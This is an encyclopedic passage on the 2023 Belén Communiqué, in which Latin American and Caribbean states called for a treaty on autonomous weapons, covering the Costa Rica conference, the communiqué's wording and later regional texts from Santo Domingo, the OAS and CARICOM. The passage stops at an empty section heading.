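# The Belén Communiqué and Costa Rica's 2023 Regional Conference on Autonomous Weapons

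## The conference in Belén: why it was called, who organised it and who came

The Belén Communiqué is a joint statement on autonomous weapons. Governments from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted it on 24 February 2023, at the end of a two-day conference that Costa Rica hosted just outside its capital, San José. In it they promised to work together for the urgent negotiation of an international treaty. The conference was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. By then, talks in Geneva had gone on for nine years without producing a binding rule.

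### The weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapons system, whether simple or sophisticated, is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. It fires when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile, such as a weight or a heat signature. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly whom or what it will hit, or where or when, as the conference announcement pointed out (the text is in Project Ploughshares' *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). A drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control falls outside the definition, though press reports often treat the two as the same. According to The Tico Times' *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, by the time of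 the conference the United Nations had documented only one use of an autonomous weapon, which involved Turkish drones in Libya in 2020.

States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with protocols on particular weapons. The talks began as informal expert meetings. In 2016 the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss the weapons and report back. Members decide everything by consensus, which in CCW practice means any one of them can block a decision.

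The CCW's consensus rule prevented its members from giving the expert group a mandate to work towards regulation at their sixth Review Conference in December 2021. A majority of states supported negotiating a legal instrument, but the news agency Pressenza reported that the conference ended without agreement on a mandate for regulation of any kind. In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch blame a handful of military powers, "notably Russia", for repeatedly blocking moves to negotiations since 2021, and count India and the United States among the consistent resisters. Docherty and Wareham want a treaty, so they are not neutral, but Klare (2023), in *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, gives much the same explanation, attributing the lack of a draft protocol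 to the consensus rule and to Russian and American opposition. The CCW's members had last agreed on something substantive in 2019, a set of guiding principles.

A second drawback of the CCW for this region is that several members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) are not parties to it and so have no vote in Geneva. They can vote in the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee handles disarmament and makes decisions by vote, so no single state can block them.

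### Bans, limits and the question of a treaty

By 2023 the states that wanted new law had largely agreed to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, usually known as the two-tier approach, but not on where to draw the line between the tiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain, and those that target people directly. It proposes limits on all others, which it set out in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) after a Geneva session in May 2023. Under this proposal, a weapon that fires at human heat signatures would be banned, while one that attacks tanks in an area without civilians, supervised by someone who can switch it off, could remain lawful.

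Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, define the first tier a little differently. They would ban weapons that target people and weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that people understand a weapon well enough, and have enough influence over it, to be responsible for its use of force. States have not agreed on an exact definition.

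Another question was what form the rules should take. A treaty or protocol creates obligations for the states that join it, while a political declaration records what its signatories intend to do. On 16 February 2023, a week before the conference, the United States published a draft declaration on military AI, which the State Department described as "a series of non-legally binding guidelines". The same day, in The Hague, the Netherlands issued a "call to action" that 57 countries endorsed, according to its own list. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended the voluntary approach by arguing that AI, if armed forces used it responsibly, would make the use of force more accurate and so protect civilians. Stop Killer Robots (2023) called the American commitments among the weakest that any state had offered.

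A treaty also has a weakness, because it binds only the states that join, and those building these weapons might stay out. Docherty argued at the conference that a binding ban also influences states that don't join, because it stigmatises the weapon. Much of the case for a treaty without the major military powers depends on that claim.

### Why Costa Rica

Costa Rica has had no army since 1 December 1948, when José Figueres Ferrer proclaimed its abolition at the Bellavista barracks in San José. When the government announced the conference, it presented the country as an unarmed democracy, neutral and a leader in peace initiatives. It recalled that Latin America and the Caribbean are free of nuclear weapons, and sided with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". It also gave a practical reason for acting, citing reports that such weapons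 were already being developed, sold and used. Its stated aim was still to revive the international debate in the CCW in Geneva "and in other international forums".

In the master's thesis *La promoción del desarme por Costa Rica*, the Costa Rican diplomat Zamora Zumbado (2025) says more bluntly that Costa Rica organised the conference because the negotiations in the expert group had stalled. Zamora Zumbado reads the country's disarmament work as "niche diplomacy", in which a small state concentrates on the few subjects where it has credibility. This work is partly self-interested, because a country without an army depends for its security on other states' respect for international law.

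The most important precedent is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The General Assembly set up the negotiations by resolution in 2016, and a Costa Rican ambassador, Elayne Whyte Gómez, chaired them through more than 220 formal and informal sessions. States adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 with 122 votes in favour. Her team included Christian Guillermet-Fernández and Maritza Chan, who had therefore seen at first hand that a process that votes can produce a disarmament treaty. In February 2023 Guillermet-Fernández, by then vice-minister for multilateral affairs, and Chan, by then ambassador to the UN, presented the newly adopted Belén Communiqué. Zamora Zumbado writes as an insider, so her praise needs some discounting, but she also warns that this kind of diplomacy depends heavily on individuals and suffers when they move to other posts.

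Costa Rica had taken part in the expert group on autonomous weapons since 2016. In 2019 it successfully pushed for wording in the group's mandate that pointed towards a normative framework. It also drew up a position paper with like-minded states ahead of the 2021 Review Conference.

Costa Rica also laid groundwork at home, described in the *Primer informe nacional voluntario sobre la aplicación del derecho internacional humanitario* (2024) by the Comisión Costarricense de Derecho Internacional Humanitario, the state's advisory commission on the laws of war. In 2020 specialists from Spain, Argentina and the United States trained 53 Costa Ricans from government, business and science in the legal, technical and ethical questions, and a national expert group, Tecnología para la Paz, began to supply the country's diplomats with material. On 10 March 2021 the foreign and science ministries launched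 a public campaign "for a country free of autonomous weapons". The expert group also proposed a bill to keep such technology, including its parts, out of weapons. The 2024 report still lists the bill as due before parliament in the second half of 2021.

### Organisers, venue and programme

The government organised the conference with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a Costa Rican non-governmental organisation that had been the ministries' partner in the 2021 campaign. The conference was held in La Ribera, in the canton of Belén, Heredia province. Many accounts give San José instead, including the ICRC's and Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). The most likely reason is that the capital is nearby and better known, and many of the campaigners had spent the first half of the week there.

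From 20 to 22 February, Stop Killer Robots held its own global meeting in San José, the campaign's fourth and its first in person since the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* reports that 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended. The theme, "digital dehumanisation", meaning the reduction of people to data points that someone then acts on, reflected a change in the campaign's demands. Kantack, a Harvard law student who had worked on the issue for more than six years, recalls that the campaign at first asked only for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control and later added the ban on targeting people. At the closing session, Guillermet-Fernández told the campaigners, "We cannot wait any longer," and discussed with them the political obstacles ahead.

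The government chose to let non-governmental and international organisations speak at the conference and sit on its panels, which gave the treaty's advocates a good deal of speaking time. The programme had a high-level segment for senior representatives, an expert panel on the social and humanitarian effects of the weapons, and statements from civil society. Speakers included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, and, on the second day, a representative of the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International.

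There was little doubt about the governments' main demand when the delegates arrived. A week earlier, Stop Killer Robots had predicted that they would call for negotiations on a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. During the meeting, Peru's foreign ministry described its own aim in almost the same words as the final text, as the state news agency Andina reported in *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023).

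### Who came

The fullest list of participants comes from the New Zealand branch of the campaign, in a statement that the news site Scoop published (Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023)). It names 29 states from the region:

- from South America: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela;
- from Mexico and Central America: Belize, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and Panama;
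- from the Caribbean islands: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Trinidad and Tobago.

*Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), a comment by the British disarmament group Article 36, presents the attendance of Caribbean states without a seat in the CCW as one of the conference's real gains.

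Thirteen states from outside the region sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States could each have blocked a decision in Geneva, but in Belén only the region's own states adopted the text. The Philippines argued for a treaty. In a speech included in the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*, its delegation said the country had already proposed a binding protocol with Latin American partners and would accept voluntary norms only as a step towards binding ones.

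### What the invited speakers asked for

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, spoke by video on 23 February. She pointed out that nine years of attempts had not produced a regulatory framework and repeated the UN's wish for a binding treaty that would keep humans responsible for decisions on the use of force.

In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target humans, with strict constraints on the others. She wanted the meeting to produce a "strong regional commitment" to negotiate and adopt a new instrument. She said that most states already supported binding rules but that political leadership was missing. She reminded Latin American and Caribbean governments of their part in the nuclear ban and the Arms Trade Treaty, and of how they had helped to prevent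 weaker standards in the CCW from undermining the existing ban on cluster munitions. She expressed no preference about where to negotiate.

In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty of Human Rights Watch saw no sign that the CCW would ever negotiate a treaty. She urged states to leave it for a process of their own or one started by the General Assembly, and said earlier treaties showed that like-minded states could finish such work in 15 months or less.

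Most of her speech explained the reasons for the two bans. She argued that machines that target people reduce them to data and are likely to carry over their programmers' biases. Weapons without meaningful human control, she said, conflict with the law in several ways. They would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants, or surrendering fighters from those who are not surrendering. They could not weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which the law leaves to the judgment of a reasonable commander at the time of the attack. It would also be hard to hold operators responsible for harm they could neither predict nor control.

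Jenkins's point about accuracy does not really answer Docherty's objection, which is mostly about the decision to attack a target. Precision helps a weapon hit the target it has already selected. However, Docherty's claim about what machines cannot judge is partly a prediction about technology, and it is less certain than her point about responsibility.

### How many states adopted the text

The New Zealand campaign's statement lists 29 regional participants but attributes the communiqué to 33 states. The usual figure is 33, which appears in the Costa Rican press, Article 36's comment, Zamora Zumbado's thesis and UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023). Latin America and the Caribbean also has 33 states in total, all of them parties to the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in the region. The four missing from the campaign's list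 are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

If the figure of 33 states is right, every state in the region adopted the text. But Docherty and Wareham wrote about a month later that "nearly every country" had done so, and put the number at "over 30". The ICRC gave a figure of 32 states in May 2023, though its president wrote 33 in an article that year, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*.

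In a later statement, Costa Rica gave another figure, 36, for the signatories of the Belén text, the similar text from the Ibero-American Summit of March 2023, or both. The summit brings together 19 Latin American states, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. All 19 are among the region's 33 states, so adding the three European countries gives 36.

Dominica, Grenada, and Saint Kitts and Nevis are not members of the Ibero-American group, so they can be among the 36 only if they adopted the Belén text. Nicaragua is a member, so it would be among the 36 whether or not it adopted the text. If someone reached 36 by counting names, and not by adding three to a total already in circulation, then the three island states joined the communiqué although the campaign's list does not show them at the conference, and Nicaragua could account for the difference between 32 and 33.

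It is unclear how absent states came to be counted. They may have consented through diplomatic channels, or the organisers may have treated the region as a bloc. The campaign's list may also be incomplete, since both The Tico Times and Zamora Zumbado write of representatives from 33 states. No official list of the adopting states appears to be public, so the exact number and Nicaragua's position remain uncertain.

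## What the Belén Communiqué says and what it leaves open

The communiqué has a preamble, in which the states give their reasons, and four commitments about what they will do next. The states agreed that they wanted a treaty, but did not settle where to negotiate it, by when, or which weapons it should ban.

### The reasons in the preamble

The states begin with the "concrete challenges" that new technologies create for peace between countries and the doubts they raise about people's future role in war. Governments need to fully understand how autonomy affects weapons and human control over them before they can assess the ethical, legal, humanitarian and security consequences, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica agrees on the need to regulate autonomous weapons*.

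The states call it "paramount to maintain meaningful human control", partly to prevent "further dehumanization of warfare" and partly so that individuals and states can be held responsible for what a weapon does. A court that tries a soldier for killing civilians asks what the soldier knew and intended, which is hard to establish if a machine picked the target hours after the soldier switched it on. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so each government could accept this passage with its own idea of control in mind.

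Docherty and Wareham of Human Rights Watch report in Just Security that the states refer to humanitarian law, international human rights law and the UN Charter. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so the reference to human rights law widens the subject to include policing and border control.

The states also invoke the Martens Clause, named after Friedrich Martens, the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference. Under the clause, custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases no treaty covers. It is relevant to autonomous weapons because no treaty deals with them specifically. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause forbids by itself. Some read it as making any weapon that offends the public conscience illegal already, while others read it only as a reminder that a gap in the treaties doesn't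 make everything lawful.

The states at Belén wanted the international community to respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework" rather than rely on the Martens Clause alone. Docherty and Wareham read "developing" as an acknowledgement that existing law has limits. That seems right, because "strengthening" alone could have meant only better compliance with present rules.

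The states also recall earlier diplomacy, starting with their active part in the Geneva expert group. A group of states had presented elements for a future framework and a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. The convention has five protocols, so a sixth would have brought autonomous weapons under an existing treaty. The Philippine delegation probably meant this draft when it mentioned a protocol in Belén.

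Some of the region's governments had also joined a statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. The Costa Rica News writes that they joined "another 60" states, while ICRC's *Autonomous weapons represent an urgent humanitarian priority today* (2023) puts the total at 70. The two figures are consistent if about ten of the states came from the region.

The last reference is to the Zone of Peace, which the heads of state and government of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States proclaimed in Havana in January 2014. The bloc had highlighted the proclamation at its Buenos Aires summit on 24 January 2023, a month before Belén. By citing the zone, the states could present a treaty on autonomous weapons as a continuation of regional policy.

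### What the four undertakings ask of a state

A communiqué can be a binding agreement if the states that adopt it intend it to be one. The International Court of Justice accepted this in 1978, in a case between Greece and Turkey, although it found that the communiqué in that case did not commit the two countries to go to court. The Belén undertakings are to collaborate, participate and keep talking, which is the language of a political commitment. A government that ignores them breaks no law, but its neighbours and campaigners can point to the promise it made.

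The states' most important undertaking is to work together for "the urgent negotiation" of a binding international instrument on autonomy in weapons, one that contains both prohibitions and regulations. A government keeps this promise if it argues for a negotiating mandate, or sponsors or votes for resolutions to that end. It breaks the promise if it opposes such a mandate or maintains that existing law is enough. The promise covers only the negotiation, so a government could keep buying or developing autonomous weapons in the meantime and decline to join the resulting treaty.

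The states also said the instrument should ensure compliance with international law and "ethical perspectives" and prevent the "social and humanitarian impact" of autonomy in weapons, as quoted in the New Zealand campaign's statement on Scoop. A treaty that only restated the laws of war would serve the legal aim but do little for the other two.

Second, the states promised to take an active part in advancing common positions to move the negotiations forward. A CCW member would do this by coordinating statements and proposals with its neighbours in Geneva, while a Caribbean state outside the CCW would do it mainly at regional meetings and in the General Assembly. The promise requires effort but not agreement, so a government that consults its neighbours and still disagrees with them has kept it.

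The third undertaking is to continue and strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society, academia and others, to draw on their experience and support. This is the easiest of the four because a foreign ministry can do it without waiting for any other state. It matters most to small ministries with few arms specialists. It also keeps governments in contact with organisations whose demands are firmer than those the governments had adopted, including a ban on weapons that target people.

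Finally, the states said they would continue their regional discussions, with a view to "possible recommendations" that they could promote in the CCW and other multilateral forums. This wording is weaker than that of the first undertaking, in which the states said they wanted urgent negotiations. Governments could therefore cite the communiqué to support either moving quickly or proceeding cautiously.

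### Where and when to negotiate

The states named the CCW as a place for their recommendations, but Docherty and Wareham, who wanted them to leave it, acknowledge that the communiqué does not specify where negotiations should take place. Some early readers read more into the text. Amnesty International welcomed "the decision to work in alternative forums", beyond the CCW, and the Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) described the conference as part of an attempt at "gradually sidelining" the Geneva talks.

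Some delegations, including Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, went further than the common text and welcomed action in forums such as the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. Many of the region's states had invested years in the CCW, while some of their Caribbean neighbours had no vote there. The phrase "other multilateral fora" suited both groups, which is probably why so many states could accept it.

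Within two weeks, speakers at the same meeting had used the communiqué to support two opposite arguments, neither of which distorted its text. When the expert group convened in Geneva on 6 March, Wareham (2023), in *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, praised the Latin American and Caribbean call and told the delegates that it was "time to leave the CCW". The ICRC also praised the call, pointed out that some of the states behind it were not yet parties to the CCW, and urged those that were to honour their commitments to develop humanitarian law.

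The communiqué contains almost nothing on timing beyond the word "urgent". Guillermet-Fernández was impatient at the campaigners' meeting, but this did not lead to a deadline. Article 36 observed that the communiqué "doesn't set a specific roadmap", and without a date or a next step, there is no way to judge whether a government is late.

### A weapon that targets people

The call for "prohibitions and regulations" commits the states to the two-tier approach, ruling out a treaty that only regulates or only bans. The call does not specify which weapons belong in which tier.

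Suppose an army puts a sentry gun on the perimeter of a base in wartime. A guard switches it on at dusk, and from then on it fires at any human-shaped heat source that crosses the fence. The guard watches a screen and can switch it off. One treaty might ban this gun because it targets people. Another might allow it if the army marks the area, keeps civilians out and has someone supervising at all times. Both treaties would contain prohibitions and regulations, as long as the second banned some other weapon, such as one whose behaviour nobody can predict.

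The preamble doesn't settle the choice between them. A government that wants the ban can cite the passage on dehumanisation, since the gun reduces a person to a heat reading. A government that prefers regulation can answer that the guard keeps meaningful human control through the off switch, and that the commander who chose the site and settings is accountable. The first government has the better argument about dehumanisation, but the communiqué presents dehumanisation as a reason for keeping human control, not as a separate rule against targeting people.

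UNA-UK read the call for prohibitions as "suggesting" that the 33 states wanted to ban certain systems, "such as those that target humans". It follows from the wording that the states wanted to ban some systems, but UNA-UK was guessing that these included systems that target humans. The guess is reasonable, since both the ICRC's president and Docherty had asked the conference for that ban.

Discussions in Geneva show why nobody could take a prohibition on targeting human beings for granted. Varella (2023) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1* that at an online consultation of the expert group on 20 February, Stop Killer Robots complained that states' proposals had not sufficiently taken it up. Austria and the State of Palestine had recommended such a prohibition in their working papers, according to Wareham, but it was still one option among several. After Belén, a declaration by CARICOM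 members named weapons that apply force against persons, and in October 2023 the UN and the ICRC jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross".

The communiqué is also broad because its undertaking isn't limited to lethal weapons. The undertaking refers to "autonomy in weapons systems", so a treaty on those lines could also cover a weapon that injures people without killing them, or one that destroys vehicles. Peru's foreign ministry, describing its aim to Andina, used the narrower term *lethal* autonomous weapons systems, which is also in the name of the Geneva expert group.

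### The Hague and Washington texts

The call to action from The Hague and the American draft declaration, both of 16 February, are also political documents. Unlike the communiqué, they cover military AI in general, which includes much more than weapons, and neither contains a call for new international law.

The Dutch government issued its call at the end of a conference it hosted with South Korea. The states that endorsed it recognised that armed forces may fall behind their rivals if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause unintended harm if they adopt it too early, without enough research and testing. On this view, armies need AI and should introduce it at the right speed and with proper checks. The State Department similarly described the American draft as a set of "best practices for responsible use of AI in a defense context". The department had not said when it would finalise the draft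 or who might endorse it, and the communiqué also lacked a timetable.

A Spanish text of the declaration, Panama's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Declaracion politica uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomia* (2024), shows the method behind the American proposal more clearly, though it may differ from the draft of February 2023. In it, the endorsing states promise to keep examining among themselves how to use military AI responsibly and lawfully, to promote the agreed measures, and to refine them or add new ones as they see fit. They acknowledge that people interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently, and set out working definitions for the declaration. The practical case for guidance is that governments can start at once and adjust as the technology changes, without first settling definitions for a treaty. The endorsing states also say that their efforts do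 not prejudice talks in other forums, so a government could endorse the declaration and stand by the Belén Communiqué without contradicting itself.

The American position was also inconsistent. At the consultation of 20 February, the US delegation proposed that the expert group organise its work under four themes, including prohibitions and regulations, and argued that this would take account of the two-tier approach. Varella points out that the declaration, then only four days old, does not recognise that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited, and that the delegation did not mention it. Washington evidently did not object to prohibition as such, at least in Geneva. But a state can accept a category of prohibited weapons without committing to a new treaty, because the list could restate what existing law already forbids.

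Supporters of binding law saw the two texts as a step in the wrong direction. Wareham objected that they accept the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complies with existing law, processes and ethical principles. She called the communiqué "significantly stronger". She said that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to be seen "doing something", and feared that the two initiatives would encourage investment in the weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) likens the American text to Russia's proposal because neither offers new international rules. In an argument addressed to industry, the ICRC (2026) expects new rules to give developers clarity, spare them costly redesigns, lower their legal risks and promote shared standards across countries.

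A government can drop a voluntary guideline when it becomes inconvenient, and neither the American nor the Dutch case includes a real answer to this. It is much less certain that guidelines cause more investment, since the states that were building these weapons were already spending heavily. The treaty would benefit developers only if the countries where they work, or at least their customers, joined it.

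The communiqué is itself a voluntary measure, so the objection to voluntary measures also applies to it. Its supporters can reply that it is a promise to seek binding rules, whereas the other two are promises to behave well under existing rules. That reply works only if the states do seek binding rules.

### A goal without a roadmap

On 3 March 2023, Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the most careful early defence of the communiqué. He conceded that it had no roadmap but valued it because it committed the states to "a clear common goal". He also thought that other regional groups could copy it, that it made political work outside the CCW normal, and that it brought in Caribbean states without a seat there. He did not expect a breakthrough at the Geneva session that month, but he hoped the CCW's stagnation would now contrast with "real political action".

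The common goal of a binding treaty was the least new of these gains. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has 125 member states according to Docherty and Wareham, had already promoted such a treaty, and several Latin American governments had helped write proposals for one. The communiqué confirmed their existing position, but it changed more for the Caribbean states outside the CCW, which now had a joint position on record.

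To write a roadmap, the states would have had to choose between staying in the CCW and leaving it, and some would probably have refused to sign. They left the choice open, which kept nearly the whole region together but produced a text that required so little of governments that they could hardly fail to honour it. Moyes was probably right that the communiqué was still an advance, though in March 2023 most of its value depended on what the governments did next.

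Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) credits regional meetings with building momentum and bringing in participants from beyond the usual arms control forums. The campaign had helped to promote such meetings, so its assessment is not independent. Better evidence that the approach worked comes from Costa Rica, which told the General Assembly that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, "conforme a lo acordado" (in accordance with what was agreed) in the Belén Communiqué. The states had left open the possibility of such a resolution in Belén, although they had not agreed on one.

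## How other regional meetings in the Americas took up the text

By September 2023, five other bodies had adopted texts on autonomous weapons. The leaders at the Ibero-American Summit copied most of the Belén Communiqué. The members of the Organization of American States (OAS), which include the United States, used some of its reasoning but left out the call for a treaty. CARICOM's members repeated the call and specified which weapons the treaty should ban, which the states at Belén had not done. Two Central American bodies also took a position.

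### Santo Domingo: the same undertakings without "urgent"

Ibero-American heads of state and government met in Santo Domingo on 25 March 2023, a month after the conference, and adopted a special communiqué on autonomous weapons. The Spanish text, *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), is from SEGIB, the permanent secretariat of the Ibero-American summits. In it, the leaders cite the February conference by title and date and present their own four points as an echo of its communiqué ("haciendo eco de este comunicado"). The preamble also shares much with the Belén Communiqué, including the passages on meaningful human control, the dictates of public conscience, the draft Protocol VI and the Zone of Peace.

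The main differences are these:

| | Belén, 24 February 2023 | Santo Domingo, 25 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted it | Government delegations from Latin America and the Caribbean | Heads of state and government of 19 Latin American countries, Spain, Portugal and Andorra |
| First undertaking | "promote the urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument | "promover la negociación" (promote the negotiation) of a binding instrument |
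| Who should answer for a weapon's effects | Individuals and states | Individuals, states and non-state armed groups |
| Victims | Absent from the passage on responsibility | "los derechos humanos de las víctimas" (the human rights of victims) |
| Where to promote recommendations | The CCW and other multilateral forums | The same |

The Santo Domingo text drops the word "urgent", which was almost the only thing the states at Belén had said about timing. A government that wants a treaty only after many more years of talks can therefore say that it is keeping to the text. The leaders gave no reason for the change. One guess is that the three European countries, none of which is listed as a participant or observer at Belén, wanted softer wording.

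The omission changes little for the Latin American governments, since nearly all of them had promised urgency a month earlier and did not retract it. The Santo Domingo text matters more for Spain and Portugal. Both belong to NATO, and both accepted the goal of a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, though they did not commit to a particular pace.

Later readers don't seem to have noticed the missing word. In a December 2023 memorandum, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2023), a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, cited the Belén and Santo Domingo texts together as highlighting the urgency of negotiating.

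The additions on armed groups and victims are in the preamble, so they give reasons but don't commit anyone to a particular step. An armed group can't join a treaty, and the leaders did not explain how to hold one responsible. The mention of victims may be more useful to negotiators. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions obliges states to assist victims on their territory, and a government that wants a similar duty for autonomous weapons could cite the Santo Domingo text.

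The leaders also wrote that "new" prohibitions and regulations are necessary ("se necesitan nuevas prohibiciones y normativas"). This rules out a weaker version of the two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit only weapons that existing law already forbids.

### Central America: two texts of uncertain content

In a September 2023 speech to Caribbean governments, Sophie Orr, the ICRC's regional director for the Americas, listed a communiqué of the Central American Integration System (SICA) and a resolution of the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN) alongside the Belén Communiqué and an OAS resolution (Orr, 2023). SICA is an organisation of governments from Central America and the Dominican Republic. PARLACEN is a regional assembly of elected members, and its resolutions to governments are advisory. Costa Rica, which hosted the Belén conference, does not belong to PARLACEN.

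It is unclear whether either text cites Belén or asks for a treaty. The SICA communiqué could still help clarify Nicaragua's position on Belén, which is also unclear. Nicaragua belongs to SICA, whose governments normally decide by consensus. If they issued the communiqué in all their names, Nicaragua presumably agreed to it.

### The OAS: Belén's reasoning without its demand

The OAS General Assembly, which met in Washington from 21 to 23 June 2023, addressed autonomous weapons in the humanitarian-law section of AG/RES. 3005, a long resolution on international law published in the OAS's *Declarations and Resolutions Adopted by the General Assembly* (2024). Several phrases are close to those of Belén and Santo Domingo. The member states wrote that the technology may "raise new questions about the role of human beings in armed conflicts", stressed the need for meaningful human control and warned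 of "further dehumanization".

They also added concerns of their own, including that new technologies could worsen discrimination, such as bias based on disability, race, gender and age. Another passage cites the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A state that develops or buys a weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Because these reviews apply existing law to each weapon, governments that see no need for a treaty also often cite them.

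The OAS member states took note of the Belén conference "and the communiqué adopted". In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The states encouraged each other to contribute to discussions and requested a joint meeting of two OAS committees, one for legal and political affairs and one for hemispheric security, before the next General Assembly. The organisation's lawyers were to report on the outcome. The states did not call for negotiations on a binding instrument anywhere in the section.

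The United States still rejected the whole section. It did so in a footnote, which OAS members can use to record objections to part of a resolution while the rest goes through. The US delegation argued that the Geneva expert group had never agreed on the term "meaningful human control" and that existing humanitarian law does not require such control. In 2023 the group had agreed only that "control" over such weapons is needed to comply with the law. The delegation also said that the paragraph on Article 36 misdescribed the article.

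Another objection concerned the draft Protocol VI, the only proposal the resolution mentioned. The US delegation pointed out that the draft had not won consensus in Geneva, and that the resolution left out a rival proposal from Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The complaint about balance was fair, although the rival proposal had not won consensus either.

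The US delegation also disagreed about the forum. The resolution describes the expert group as "an appropriate forum" for debate, while the US footnote calls it "the appropriate multilateral forum". The resolution's wording would let states take the subject to the UN General Assembly as well, but the US wording would confine them to a body where the United States can block decisions.

It is unclear whether the two OAS committees ever held their joint meeting. The humanitarian-law section that the General Assembly adopted a year later does not mention one.

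### Port of Spain: a regional position on what to ban

The Caribbean governments began with the CCW itself, holding a two-day CARICOM workshop in Port of Spain in July 2023 on getting more states to join the convention. Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general, Reginald Armour, told participants that the region must not hesitate in its preparations, as Caribbean Times' *CARIBBEAN-Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* reported. The threat from criminal groups, gangs and terrorists had already come up at the workshop, according to Jamaica Observer's *Region urged to be fully prepared to deal with lethal autonomous weapons* (2023).

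On 5 and 6 September CARICOM governments met again in Port of Spain for a conference on the human impacts of autonomous weapons. CARICOM's Implementation Agency for Crime and Security (IMPACS), which works mainly on crime and border security, hosted it with Armour's office, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and Soka Gakkai International. Officials from the Caribbean Court of Justice, the region's public health agency and its Regional Security System also attended, as did the ICRC and observer countries, according to a CARICOM press release.

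Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, addressed the conference. Grenada, which is not on the New Zealand campaign's list of states at Belén, also sent its UN ambassador. The delegates adopted the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems on the second day.

Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes a passage in which the states undertake to work towards a binding instrument. The instrument would ban both "unpredictable or uncontrollable" systems that can use force without meaningful human control and systems "designed or employed to apply force against persons". It would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

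This settles the case of the sentry gun on the perimeter fence, which the Belén wording left open. It no longer matters that a guard can switch the gun off, because the gun applies force against persons. The words "or employed" also cover a weapon built to destroy vehicles if an army uses it against people.

The two bans are close to those that the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the campaign had proposed, which is unsurprising since the campaign co-organised the conference. Still, the governments accepted the ban on targeting people, which states' proposals in Geneva had often neglected.

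The first ban is less clear than the second because its scope depends largely on how unpredictable or uncontrollable a system must be to fall under it. The states would need something like the ICRC's test of whether users can predict and explain a weapon's effects, and they would still have to agree on what counts as meaningful human control.

CARICOM's release quotes a call for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument, restoring the word "urgent," which the Ibero-American leaders had dropped. Neither the release nor the campaign's account mentions the Belén Communiqué, and it is uncertain whether the full Declaration cites it. The Declaration shares Belén's treaty goal and two-tier approach but contains far more on crime.

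### Gangs, police and borders

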